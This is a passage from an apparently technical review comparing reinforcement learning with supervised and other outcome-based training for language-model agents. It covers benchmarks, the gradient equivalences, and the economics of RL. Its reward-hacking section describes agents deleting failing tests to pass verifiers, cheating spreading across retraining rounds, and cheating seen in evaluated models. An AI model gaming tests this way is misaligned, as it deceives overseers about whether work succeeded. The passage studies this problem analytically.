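Memorization may explain some of the rest. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining, and finds that only correct rewards give steady gains on problems it can't have seen. The coin-toss reward and the other weak rewards also did little on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data ended.

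But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards on training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping rules.

A higher score after RL doesn't show that RL taught a skill. To show that it did, researchers would need to find that the gain disappears with random rewards, and that it appears in other model families and on problems newer than the model. Most of the agent experiments on recovery, searching and household chores used Qwen models too. AgentRL's results are probably too large for random rewards to have produced, and its one non-Qwen model also did well. Still, repeating the experiments with random rewards would show how much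 of each gain came from the reward.

### Agents that learn only one job

An agent can learn its training task properly and still be of little use elsewhere. In AgentRL, Zhang and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on one kind of task each, and another copy on all five. These are their success rates, in per cent:

| Trained on | Household chores | Databases | Linked facts | Linux | Shopping |
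|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Household chores | 89.7 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Databases | 0.2 | 73.9 | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Linked facts | 4.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 40.3 | 19.5 |
| Linux | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | 39.8 | 22.0 |
| Shopping | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| All five | 91.5 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 43.6 | 58.5 |

Training an agent on one task often made it worse at others. The shopping agent never completed a household chore, and every single-task agent got worse at questions about linked facts unless it had trained on them. The reward doesn't penalize these losses, because the model never attempts the other tasks during training.

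Some skills did transfer. Every specialist improved on the Linux tasks, and the database agent scored slightly higher on them than the Linux agent did. The agents probably learned some general skills, such as how to format a tool call and submit an answer in time.

Training one model on all five tasks removed most of the damage. The model averaged 67.7%, against 67.8% for the best specialist on each task. Tasks with larger or more variable advantages can dominate the updates, so Zhang and colleagues rescaled the advantages to give each task the same mean and spread. In a separate comparison, the average fell from 65.0% to 59.4% without this step.

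A model that can do five tasks isn't necessarily good at a sixth. On an unfamiliar test of tool use, the largest AgentRL model improved only slightly, mostly on tasks with several turns, where its score rose from 16.2% to 19.2%. Training by imitation can generalize just as poorly. For example, Xiao and colleagues' web-browsing data made GLM-4.5 much worse at customer-service tasks. More varied training tasks seem to be the remedy in both cases.

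### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose an agent can't find the fault in the date filter, so it deletes the two failing tests. If the verifier runs only the remaining tests, the attempt earns a reward of 1. If the other seven attempts in its group leave the tests in place and fail, GRPO gives this attempt an advantage of +2.65, which makes the agent more likely to delete tests again.

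Douglas and colleagues' formula for retraining an agent on its successful attempts shows how quickly cheating could spread. Suppose the agent cheats in 1% of its attempts and always gets away with it, while its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of cheating by five, so cheating rises to 56% of attempts after three rounds and 86% after four. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, the share would be only about 1.4% after three rounds. This simple calculation assumes that the agent doesn't get better at honest work in the meantime. It suggests that cheating spreads fastest on the tasks that are hardest for the agent, which are also the ones developers most want it to improve on.

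*Checking the Checkers* notes that a model must also be capable enough to trigger a verifier's error before it can exploit it. The paper cites an experiment in which a Llama model, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it to hack. A stronger model may therefore find faults in a verifier that had seemed reliable.

Cheating can also make an agent's abilities very hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider the results robust.

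METR tested a finished model, so its figures don't show that RL caused the cheating. Tao and colleagues' coding agent had no RL stage of its own, yet it apparently looked up official fixes when it could. RL is still an obvious possible cause, because it rewards a successful cheat as much as an honest repair. Imitation teaches a model to cheat only if the demonstrations contain cheating, and developers can search them for it before training.

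### Adjusting abilities or creating them

*Position: RL Should Be Used to Adjust Foundation Models, NOT Abused* (ICML 2026) argues from problems like these that pretraining and supervised examples give a model its abilities, and that RL mostly makes the model use them more reliably. It therefore recommends, as a default, that developers use supervision first wherever they have it and save RL for the failures that remain. The paper accepts that starting with RL may sometimes work.

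Its main evidence is that recent training recipes modelled on DeepSeek-R1 increasingly include a supervised stage before RL, and that RL helps most when a model can already succeed occasionally. Under its stricter standard of proof, anyone who claims that RL created an ability should compare methods at equal compute, test what happens without the supervised stage, and look for weaknesses in the verifier.

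The findings on starting models support this view. Llama needed examples of good habits before RL could much improve its performance on Countdown, and in Hou and colleagues' coding experiments, most of the weaker model's improvement came from imitating a larger one.

On long tasks, however, it is hard to distinguish adjusting an ability from creating one. In the earlier example of a task that needs twenty actions in a row, the model could already take each action, but it almost never completed the sequence until RL made each one more likely. One could say that RL adjusted an ability if abilities are defined by single actions, or created one if they are defined by whole tasks, which are what someone who wants a bug fixed cares about.

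The gains in recovering from mistakes also make "adjustment" sound like too small a word, although demonstrations of recovery might have done as much.

The advice to use supervision first is sound for most developers. At the frontier, examples can still teach an agent the right format and some useful habits, but not how to do the hardest tasks.

### When reinforcement learning works dependably

WebShop was the only task in *RAGEN* on which both PPO and GRPO improved quickly without collapsing. The model's rewards started fairly high and kept varying between attempts. WebShop's shopping tasks also resemble text that a language model has seen many times. Larger models did much better than smaller ones at WebShop and the bandit task, but only slightly better at Sokoban and FrozenLake, which have little in common with ordinary text.

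AgentRL began under similar conditions. Its Qwen models could already complete some tasks of each type, and its tasks were varied enough to keep one skill from displacing another.

RL therefore seems most dependable when the model already succeeds some of the time, reliably produces valid actions, and practises on the full range of work it will have to do. The verifier also has to be harder to fool than the task is to complete. As models improve, they succeed more often at the start of training, but this last condition gets harder to meet because they are also more likely to find ways to fool the verifier.

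## Learning from outcomes by other methods

When a model sometimes succeeds and a sound verifier can identify the successful attempts, fine-tuning the model on those attempts is simpler than RL. Many people would call this SFT, but its first update moves the model in the same direction as RL would. With other methods that look less like RL, a model still learns from the results of its actions. Whether an agent was made "without RL" can therefore depend on which methods count as RL.

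### The same direction

Suppose a model π_θ makes an attempt *y* at a task, and the reward *r*(*y*) is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is then the success rate, *p*. RL follows its gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises *p* fastest:

$$\nabla p=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

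The second step uses the fact that the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. SFT on the model's own successes averages the same log-probability gradient, but only over attempts that succeeded:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid r=1\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]}{p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p}$$

The RL and SFT updates differ only by the factor 1/*p*, where *p* is the pass rate. If two of eight attempts at the date filter pass, RL adds up the gradients of those two and divides the sum by eight, while SFT divides it by two. SFT therefore takes a step four times as long in the same direction, and a developer could cancel the difference by changing the learning rate.

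The result also holds for an agent's trajectories, because the probabilities of the environment's replies don't depend on θ and drop out of the gradient. With many tasks, it holds if the developer makes the same number of attempts at each and keeps every success. Keeping one success per task would give hard tasks more weight than RL does.

GRPO's use of failures doesn't change this on average. Subtracting the mean reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected direction for a single task.

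### Where they part

The match is exact only while the attempts come from the current model. After the first update, RL weights each attempt by ρ, its probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, while plain SFT keeps the weight at 1.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe SFT on filtered data as maximising a lower bound on the RL objective. One can see why from the inequality ρ ≥ 1 + log ρ:

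$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\rho\, r\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[r\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The left side is the RL objective and the right side is the SFT objective. They are equal when ρ = 1, and the gap between them grows as the model changes. Qin and Springenberg added importance weights to SFT, which tightens the bound, and report 66.7% on AIME 2024.

Failed attempts matter more in training when they come from an earlier version of the model. Training can keep lowering the probability of a failed attempt indefinitely, which can ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing failures prevents this but also keeps the model close to the version that produced the data, so it can't improve much before the developer has to collect new attempts.

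SFT also has no explicit limit on drift. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on web agents, points out that only the number of training rounds limits it.

### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

RL with a drift penalty maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, π₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy for this objective is

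$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see this, solve the formula for *r*(*y*) and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

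With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by *e*^(1/β). If the starting model succeeds 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, which is a success rate of 65%. The relative probabilities of the successful attempts don't change. As β approaches zero, the policy becomes the starting model with its failures filtered out.

A developer with a verifier can get the same result without training by running the starting model until an attempt passes. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, eight attempts are enough 83% of the time. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same mathematics to simulate RL on agents whose parameters the developer can't change.

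This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that RL on mathematics mostly favours solutions the base model could already produce. But a filter is of little use to an agent that succeeds once in a million attempts. RL can raise that agent's success rate gradually, starting from easier tasks. Training can also carry over to tasks that have no verifier.

Filtering also differs from RL in how it treats luck. The model doesn't choose the environment's replies, and a filter keeps attempts that succeeded by chance. In the three-card game, conditioning on a win still favours opening with a heart, whereas RL with a small β would nearly always play three diamonds.

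Training also may not reach the optimum. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, reaching it would multiply the odds of success by *e*^1000, so the length of training probably limited the drift more than the penalty did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a similar point, that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen amount of drift.

Adding rounds of filtering can have the same effect as lowering β. Douglas and colleagues' formula for *k* rounds of retraining on wins in a one-move game matches Korbak and colleagues' formula when the reward is the logarithm of the chance of winning and β = 1/*k*. Each extra round therefore loosens the limit on drift.

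### Training on successes and on preferences

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model makes several attempts at each task, a verifier discards the failures, and SFT on the rest produces the model for the next round. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared this with RL on mathematics. The scores are averages over three benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
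|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Rejection sampling | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Rejection sampling, corrected for stale attempts | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

The correction consists of RL's probability ratio and clipping. Using the ratio without clipping did worse than using neither. The Llama results are better evidence, because this Qwen model gained 21 points even when rewards were random.

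Corrected rejection sampling learned faster than GRPO for about the first hundred rounds, but then it slowed and GRPO overtook it. By then, the model trained with rejection sampling was giving much less varied answers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on failures helps preserve exploration. One possible reason is that when every attempt at a task succeeds, GRPO makes no reward-driven change to the model, while rejection sampling still makes the particular answers it sampled more likely.

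Failures didn't always help, though. In a simpler RL algorithm that scored failures −1, removing the tasks on which every attempt failed gave the largest improvement. GRPO ignores these tasks automatically, and Xiong and colleagues think this explains most of its advantage over the simpler algorithm.

For agents, the evidence is less favourable to rejection sampling. *Agent Q* reports that this method tends to do worse than standard RL. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains a computer-use agent with repeated rounds of SFT on verified trajectories, restarting from the same checkpoint each time to avoid drift. It then adds RL to "break through the capability plateau".

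Preference training uses failures by pairing them with successes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on the reweighting formula, which can be rearranged to give

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Subtracting one attempt's reward from another's cancels the unknown *Z*. A developer can therefore train the model so that its own probability ratios predict which attempt is better. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, the Qwen model averaged 48.8% after repeated rounds of DPO on its own answers, which was lower than its average with plain rejection sampling.

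### A teacher for the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation keeps the student's attempts but replaces the verifier with a stronger model. The student acts, and at each token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token. Training reduces

$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

where *h_t* is the text so far, including the student's own mistakes. This is close to DAgger, with a language model as the expert. Unlike in RL, the student gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.

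Alibaba reported in 2025 that this method improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model more than RL did, using about a tenth of the processor time. But the teacher had itself been trained with RL, so the method still depended on RL even though the student didn't need its own RL training.

Developers make the same trade-off in other fields. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method that trains a separate policy for each task with RL, then trains a general-purpose robot model on those policies' attempts with SFT. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) distinguishes training on attempts by stronger models, such as GPT-5, from repeated training on a model's own output, which can work without a stronger model.

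### Consequences without a reward

An agent can also learn from the results of its actions when nobody scores them. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the untrained agent proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. The program carries them out and records what happens, such as an error message after an invalid date on a booking form.

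The model learns from these records in two ways. In the first, it learns to predict the result of each action and then to copy the expert. In the second, it compares the result of its own action with the result of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. If the user wants a shirt for under $20, for example, the explanation might be that the red one costs $30. The model then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

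Neither method uses a reward, though the second assumes that the expert chose well. These are the success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47.3% | 80.5% |
| Imitation with self-written reasons, without seeing results | 25.0% | 74.2% |
| Imitation, then DPO with the expert's action preferred | 53.1% | 82.8% |
| Predicting results, then imitation | 58.6% | 85.9% |
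| Explanations based on results | 58.2% | 85.2% |

In the second row, asking the model to explain the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to made it worse, so the gain in the last row came from seeing those outcomes rather than from extra reasoning. DPO training collapsed within tens of steps, and the table gives the best scores from before the collapse, so they overstate how well DPO worked.

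These results also suggest that the SFT agent in Liu and Qian's comparison was weak. It completed 5.8% of ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms. In a somewhat different set-up, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues trained by imitation completed 64.1% on ALFWorld's unfamiliar test set, and about 71% after either use of its own experience.

The method still needs expert demonstrations, though fewer of them. On WebShop, it beat imitation learning with an eighth of the demonstrations. Scores rose further when Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO on three of the benchmarks, so RL was still useful. Models that had learned from their own experience before GRPO stayed ahead of those that had only imitated demonstrations. GRPO did worst when applied to the original chat models without a supervised stage first.

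### Searching over parameters

RL explores by sampling different actions from one model. Evolution strategies explore by making slightly different models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, add random noise to all of a model's parameters to make 30 variants, score each variant's answers, and move the original towards the noise that worked best:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

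Here ε_*n* is the noise added to variant *n*, *Z_n* is its reward, standardised as in GRPO, and α is the step size. The method scores a whole set of parameters at once, so it does not need to assign credit to individual tokens. It also needs only as much memory as running the model.

Qiu and colleagues used evolutionary search to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, from 31.2% to 66.8%. PPO and GRPO reached between 52.8% and 55.1%. The search succeeded with 30 samples in a space of billions of dimensions, where one would expect it to fail. Qiu and colleagues tuned the RL runs separately for each model but used one setting for all the evolution runs.

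That advantage may not hold more widely. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on other reasoning problems with matched computation. GRPO improved single-attempt accuracy more, while evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts. In the easier of two settings, GRPO scored below the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. This is the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found, and evolution strategies largely avoided it.

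Researchers disagree about the side effects of evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the method moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did and steadily damaged an existing skill. Ba and colleagues found that most of this movement had little effect on performance, and they attributed the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. Most of these tests use problems with a single answer, but *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) extends the method to tool-using and web agents. It argues that the method's advantages over RL are greatest on long tasks.

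### Rewriting the prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a system's prompts without changing the model's parameters. Its program runs the system on a few tasks, then gives a language model the current prompt, the record and score of each attempt, and any explanation of the score, such as a compiler's error message. The language model identifies what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on those tasks, the program adds it to a pool. The program then picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one task, so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

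For questions that require two searches, the system began with a one-line instruction to produce a query and ended with a page of advice. The advice includes naming the wider region in the second search if the question asks about that region but the first search only returned a description of a small parish. Zhai and colleagues' RL agent learned something similar, but it is stored in the agent's parameters, which people can't read.

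With Qwen3-8B, GEPA averaged 54.9% across six benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 45.2% for the original prompts. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GRPO scored higher on the AIME 2025 competition, 38% to 32%, presumably because better instructions help less there than practice.

But the GRPO baseline may be weak. It raised the HotpotQA score by only one point, although Jin and colleagues found that RL on such questions could help a great deal. Agrawal and colleagues also started from a finished chat model, and GEPA depends on a model good enough to diagnose failures from a written record. So GEPA can replace a further RL stage on some tasks, but these results don't show whether a model never trained with RL could revise its prompts as effectively.

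### Rejecting feedback or rejecting an algorithm

All these methods let a model act and then use information it didn't already have, such as test results, a teacher's probabilities or the page that appears after a click. The self-written explanations in Zhang and colleagues' work contained no such information, and they made the agent worse. Learning from outcomes requires neither a single score for each attempt nor a change to the model's parameters.

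*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) offers one reason why this kind of feedback is so useful. For many problems, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. A developer can therefore train a good judge on relatively little data, then search only among policies that score well with the judge. This explains why a judge and practice are valuable, and would apply to rejection sampling as well as to GRPO.

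The labels SFT and RL don't cleanly separate training methods, because one can sometimes be written as a form of the other. Jiang and colleagues show that even SFT on someone else's demonstration has the same gradient as RL with an unusual reward. The demonstrated response gets a reward of one divided by the model's probability of writing it, and every other response gets zero. If the model would write the demonstration once in a thousand attempts, the reward is 1,000. But in SFT the model never makes those attempts, so the matching gradient doesn't mean that it learns from practice. In the other direction, *Q-SFT* implements Q-learning, a well-known RL method, as a modified form of SFT.

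*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents an "RL-free" method that matches RL on mathematics with far less computation. The method trains on contrasts between the base model's own attempts, at the few points where the model is unsure what to write next. It still needs feedback on which attempts are better, so calling RL unnecessary here means that a model can learn from this feedback without a compute-intensive RL algorithm.

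Most claims that RL is unnecessary seem to rest on methods that still learn from outcomes. Copying a teacher's trajectories removes outcome feedback from the student's training, but the teachers behind the best imitation agents had themselves learned from reward. Prompting a model like PaLM comes closer to using no outcome feedback at all, but it produced much weaker agents.

Replacing RL with rejection sampling does not prevent reward hacking, because an attempt that deletes the failing tests passes the filter and becomes training data. Training a model to predict the results of its actions avoids this particular incentive, because the model is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions, whether or not the tests pass.

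## Why developers reach for reinforcement learning

Developers have spent far more on reinforcement learning since 2024, even though it is unstable, rewards cheating, and can often be replaced by simpler methods of learning from outcomes. They use it because customers want agents that can finish work alone, and because checking a long piece of work often costs less than demonstrating it.

### Gwern's case for agents

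The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued well before ChatGPT that developers would end up choosing agents trained with RL. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested that advanced AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps. Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the best one to the driver, who decides whether to take it. An agent would score the routes in the same way and then drive the car itself.

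Gwern thinks agents are worth more because they don't wait for people. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, faster software can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a supervisor causes half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double its speed.

The same limit applies to a coding agent that asks permission before every action. Suppose it fixes a bug in 60 actions, and each action takes the model 5 seconds to generate and a programmer 15 seconds to approve. The job takes 20 minutes. It would still take 15 minutes if the model responded instantly, while the existing model could finish in 5 minutes without approvals.

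Human supervisors may also stop improving the result. In advanced chess, where people play with a computer's help, the human players at first chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

This is an argument for autonomy, and it supports RL only indirectly. A loop like the one in Codex can run without approvals no matter how developers trained the model, though Gwern treats autonomy and RL as the same thing. But a company can't sensibly remove the programmer unless the agent usually succeeds and can recover from its mistakes, and RL seems to help with both.

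Gwern also argues that learning to act makes a system more capable, even at answering questions. A tool learns from whatever data it receives, while an agent can decide which data to collect, how long to think and when to consult another program. Similarly, a medical trial that checks results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. He adds a short proof that the best agent, given enough data to learn when acting is useless, must be at least as good as the best tool, because it can always choose to only answer.

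The proof compares the best possible systems without accounting for developers' budgets. An agent that could match a predictor in principle might cost far more to train. Some of Gwern's examples also don't need RL. He counts attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others, as a kind of action, but language models learn attention through ordinary prediction training.

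His point about choosing how long to think has held up much better. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that RL let an early reasoning model make good use of about 30 times as much written reasoning. The extra reasoning raised the model's score much more than RL did at a fixed length.

### Barak's reply

In 2023, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepted that developers could make useful agents out of models like GPT-4, but argued that most of a model's intelligence would still come from prediction. By his account, 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5 had gone into the next-token predictor, which provided most of the model's ability, and a light adapter then turned the predictor into a chatbot. A developer can run trillions of training steps on existing text, but not if the model has to act and wait for a reward each time. If intelligence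 grows with the computation spent on training, then most of it must come from prediction.

Gwern would accept part of this, since he calls RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but recommends it for learning to control complex things. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected more directly, replying to Barak that training a network on varied, difficult tasks would give it knowledge and agency together.

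Barak's 99.9% no longer describes every leading model. Ord estimates that RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. But in July 2025, the AI company xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used as much computation for RL as for pretraining on its model Grok 4. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

The share varies a lot between companies. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated in January that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much on post-training as on pretraining. They put Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro at probably under 5%. Post-training here includes SFT as well as RL, and the companies haven't confirmed these numbers.

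Kourabi and Patel also believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training alone, which is more than a light adapter should be able to deliver. Still, all those models depended on what GPT-4o had learned by prediction, and a training stage's share of the computation doesn't measure how much the stage contributed to the resulting ability.

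*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the best plan gives pretraining the largest share of the computation. RL's share first rises and then falls as the total budget grows. At a given budget, better pretraining makes it worthwhile to spend a larger fraction on RL. This result is theoretical but plausible, since a model that knows more would succeed more often and so give RL more to reward. Barak may therefore be right that most of the computation should go to pretraining, while Gwern is right that developers have good reason to add RL.

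### What customers are buying

Coding agents are the clearest evidence of demand. Anthropic announced that Claude Code's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by November 2025, six months after its general release. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's total revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. That figure includes chat subscriptions and other uses of the models, so it doesn't measure revenue from agents alone.

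The benefit to customers is less clear. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Companies may be investing before they see returns, or employees may spend the time that agents save on checking the agents' work.

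OpenAI's GDPval tests models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. As Kourabi and Patel describe it, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, tied or won 71% of the time. A customer who doesn't know which pieces of work belong to the other 29% has to check all of them. Raising the success rate enough to drop those checks could be worth far more to a customer than the same gain from a lower starting point, which gives developers a reason to keep paying for more reliability.

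### When checking is cheaper than showing

Frontier developers who want their models to do better on long tasks need either human demonstrations, which are scarce, or a way to score the models' attempts. A verifier can take a lot of work to build, but it can then score any number of attempts, including those by later models.

As an example with invented prices, suppose a professional charges $500 to demonstrate a five-hour task, a reliable test costs $1,000 to write, and each attempt by the model costs $2. Writing the test and running 64 attempts would cost $1,128. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, this yields about six successful trajectories at roughly $176 each. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the expected cost per success is about $1,760, and paying the professional is cheaper.

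Demonstrations can therefore be a better use of money early on, when the model rarely succeeds. As the model improves, its own attempts become a cheaper source of successful examples.

Software already has many of the tests that RL needs. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source projects. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards, and the fix broke nothing else. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, to train its V3.2 model.

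In other fields, developers have to construct both the tasks and the checks. They hire bankers, doctors and lawyers to write realistic tasks, and often the solutions and marking schemes too. Computer-use agents need copies of websites to practise on. These often cost about $20,000 each, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 sites would cost $6 million, a modest sum for OpenAI, which can reuse them for later models. More than 35 companies were selling such environments by January 2026.

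Checks can also be slow and expensive. A biological experiment may cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours or days, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times at trivial cost. The technical incentive to use RL should therefore be strongest in software and much weaker in laboratory science, even if customers wanted agents for both equally.

The attempts remain useful after RL ends, because developers add the saved trajectories to later models' mid-training, as Kourabi and Patel report.

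### How little one attempt can teach

RL also needs a great deal of computation for the information it provides. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, a result of pass or fail carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is 50%. It falls to about 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because a failure that everyone expected tells the model very little.

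In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token during most of pretraining. A 10,000-token mathematical solution gives at most 1 bit when a program checks only the answer. An agent working on a task that would take a person an hour or two might write a million tokens for the same bit. Per unit of computation, RL on such tasks offers the model roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining.

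He acknowledges that these are upper limits, and that a model may not learn everything available from either source. A verifier that scores partial success can also supply more than one bit. The bits differ in value too, since knowing whether a repair worked is more useful to a coding agent than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

Ord suspects that the drawback of reinforcement learning will be a lack of breadth, with models improving on the tasks developers choose and gaining little elsewhere. AgentRL's results fit this view, since training a specialist model on one kind of task often made it worse at others. If he is right, developers will have to buy environments for each new kind of work.

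RL looked like a bargain at first because developers started from so little of it. If a company has spent *r* times as much on RL as on pretraining, ten times as much RL multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10*r*)/(1 + *r*):

| RL computation compared with pretraining | Total cost after a tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

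The benefits of RL don't grow in proportion to the computation used. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 that raising accuracy on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL. Letting the model reason for longer achieves the same gain with 100 times as much computation per question. In October 2025, he expected that developers could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL.

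These estimates come mainly from one company's results in mathematics, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of one of the charts. Models have kept improving since then, but companies rarely publish how much of the improvement came from extra RL. The two ways of spending are also hard to compare, because a company pays for RL once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. A heavily used agent can therefore justify an expensive training run.

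### Web agents and the cost of a teacher

In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) measured when RL is a better use of compute than more imitation. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 8 billion as the student. They first trained the student on the teacher's successful trajectories, saving copies at several points, and then continued training some of those copies with GRPO.

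They tested the agents on MiniWoB++, a set of simple web tasks that take two to five steps, and on WorkArena, which consists of office tasks that take three to ten. New goals are fresh versions of tasks the student had practised, and new tasks are ones it had never seen. The success rates were:

| Agent | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
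| Student before training | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| RL only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

On MiniWoB++, SFT alone reached its best score after about 11 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Training that switched from SFT to RL partway through reached that score after about 6 exaFLOPs and then exceeded it. The totals include the computation the teacher used, even on failed attempts.

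RL saved computation here partly because the teacher that generated the demonstrations was almost nine times the student's size, while the student's own attempts took fairly little computation. Someone who already has a large collection of trajectories would not need to run the teacher again, so they would probably save less by switching to RL.

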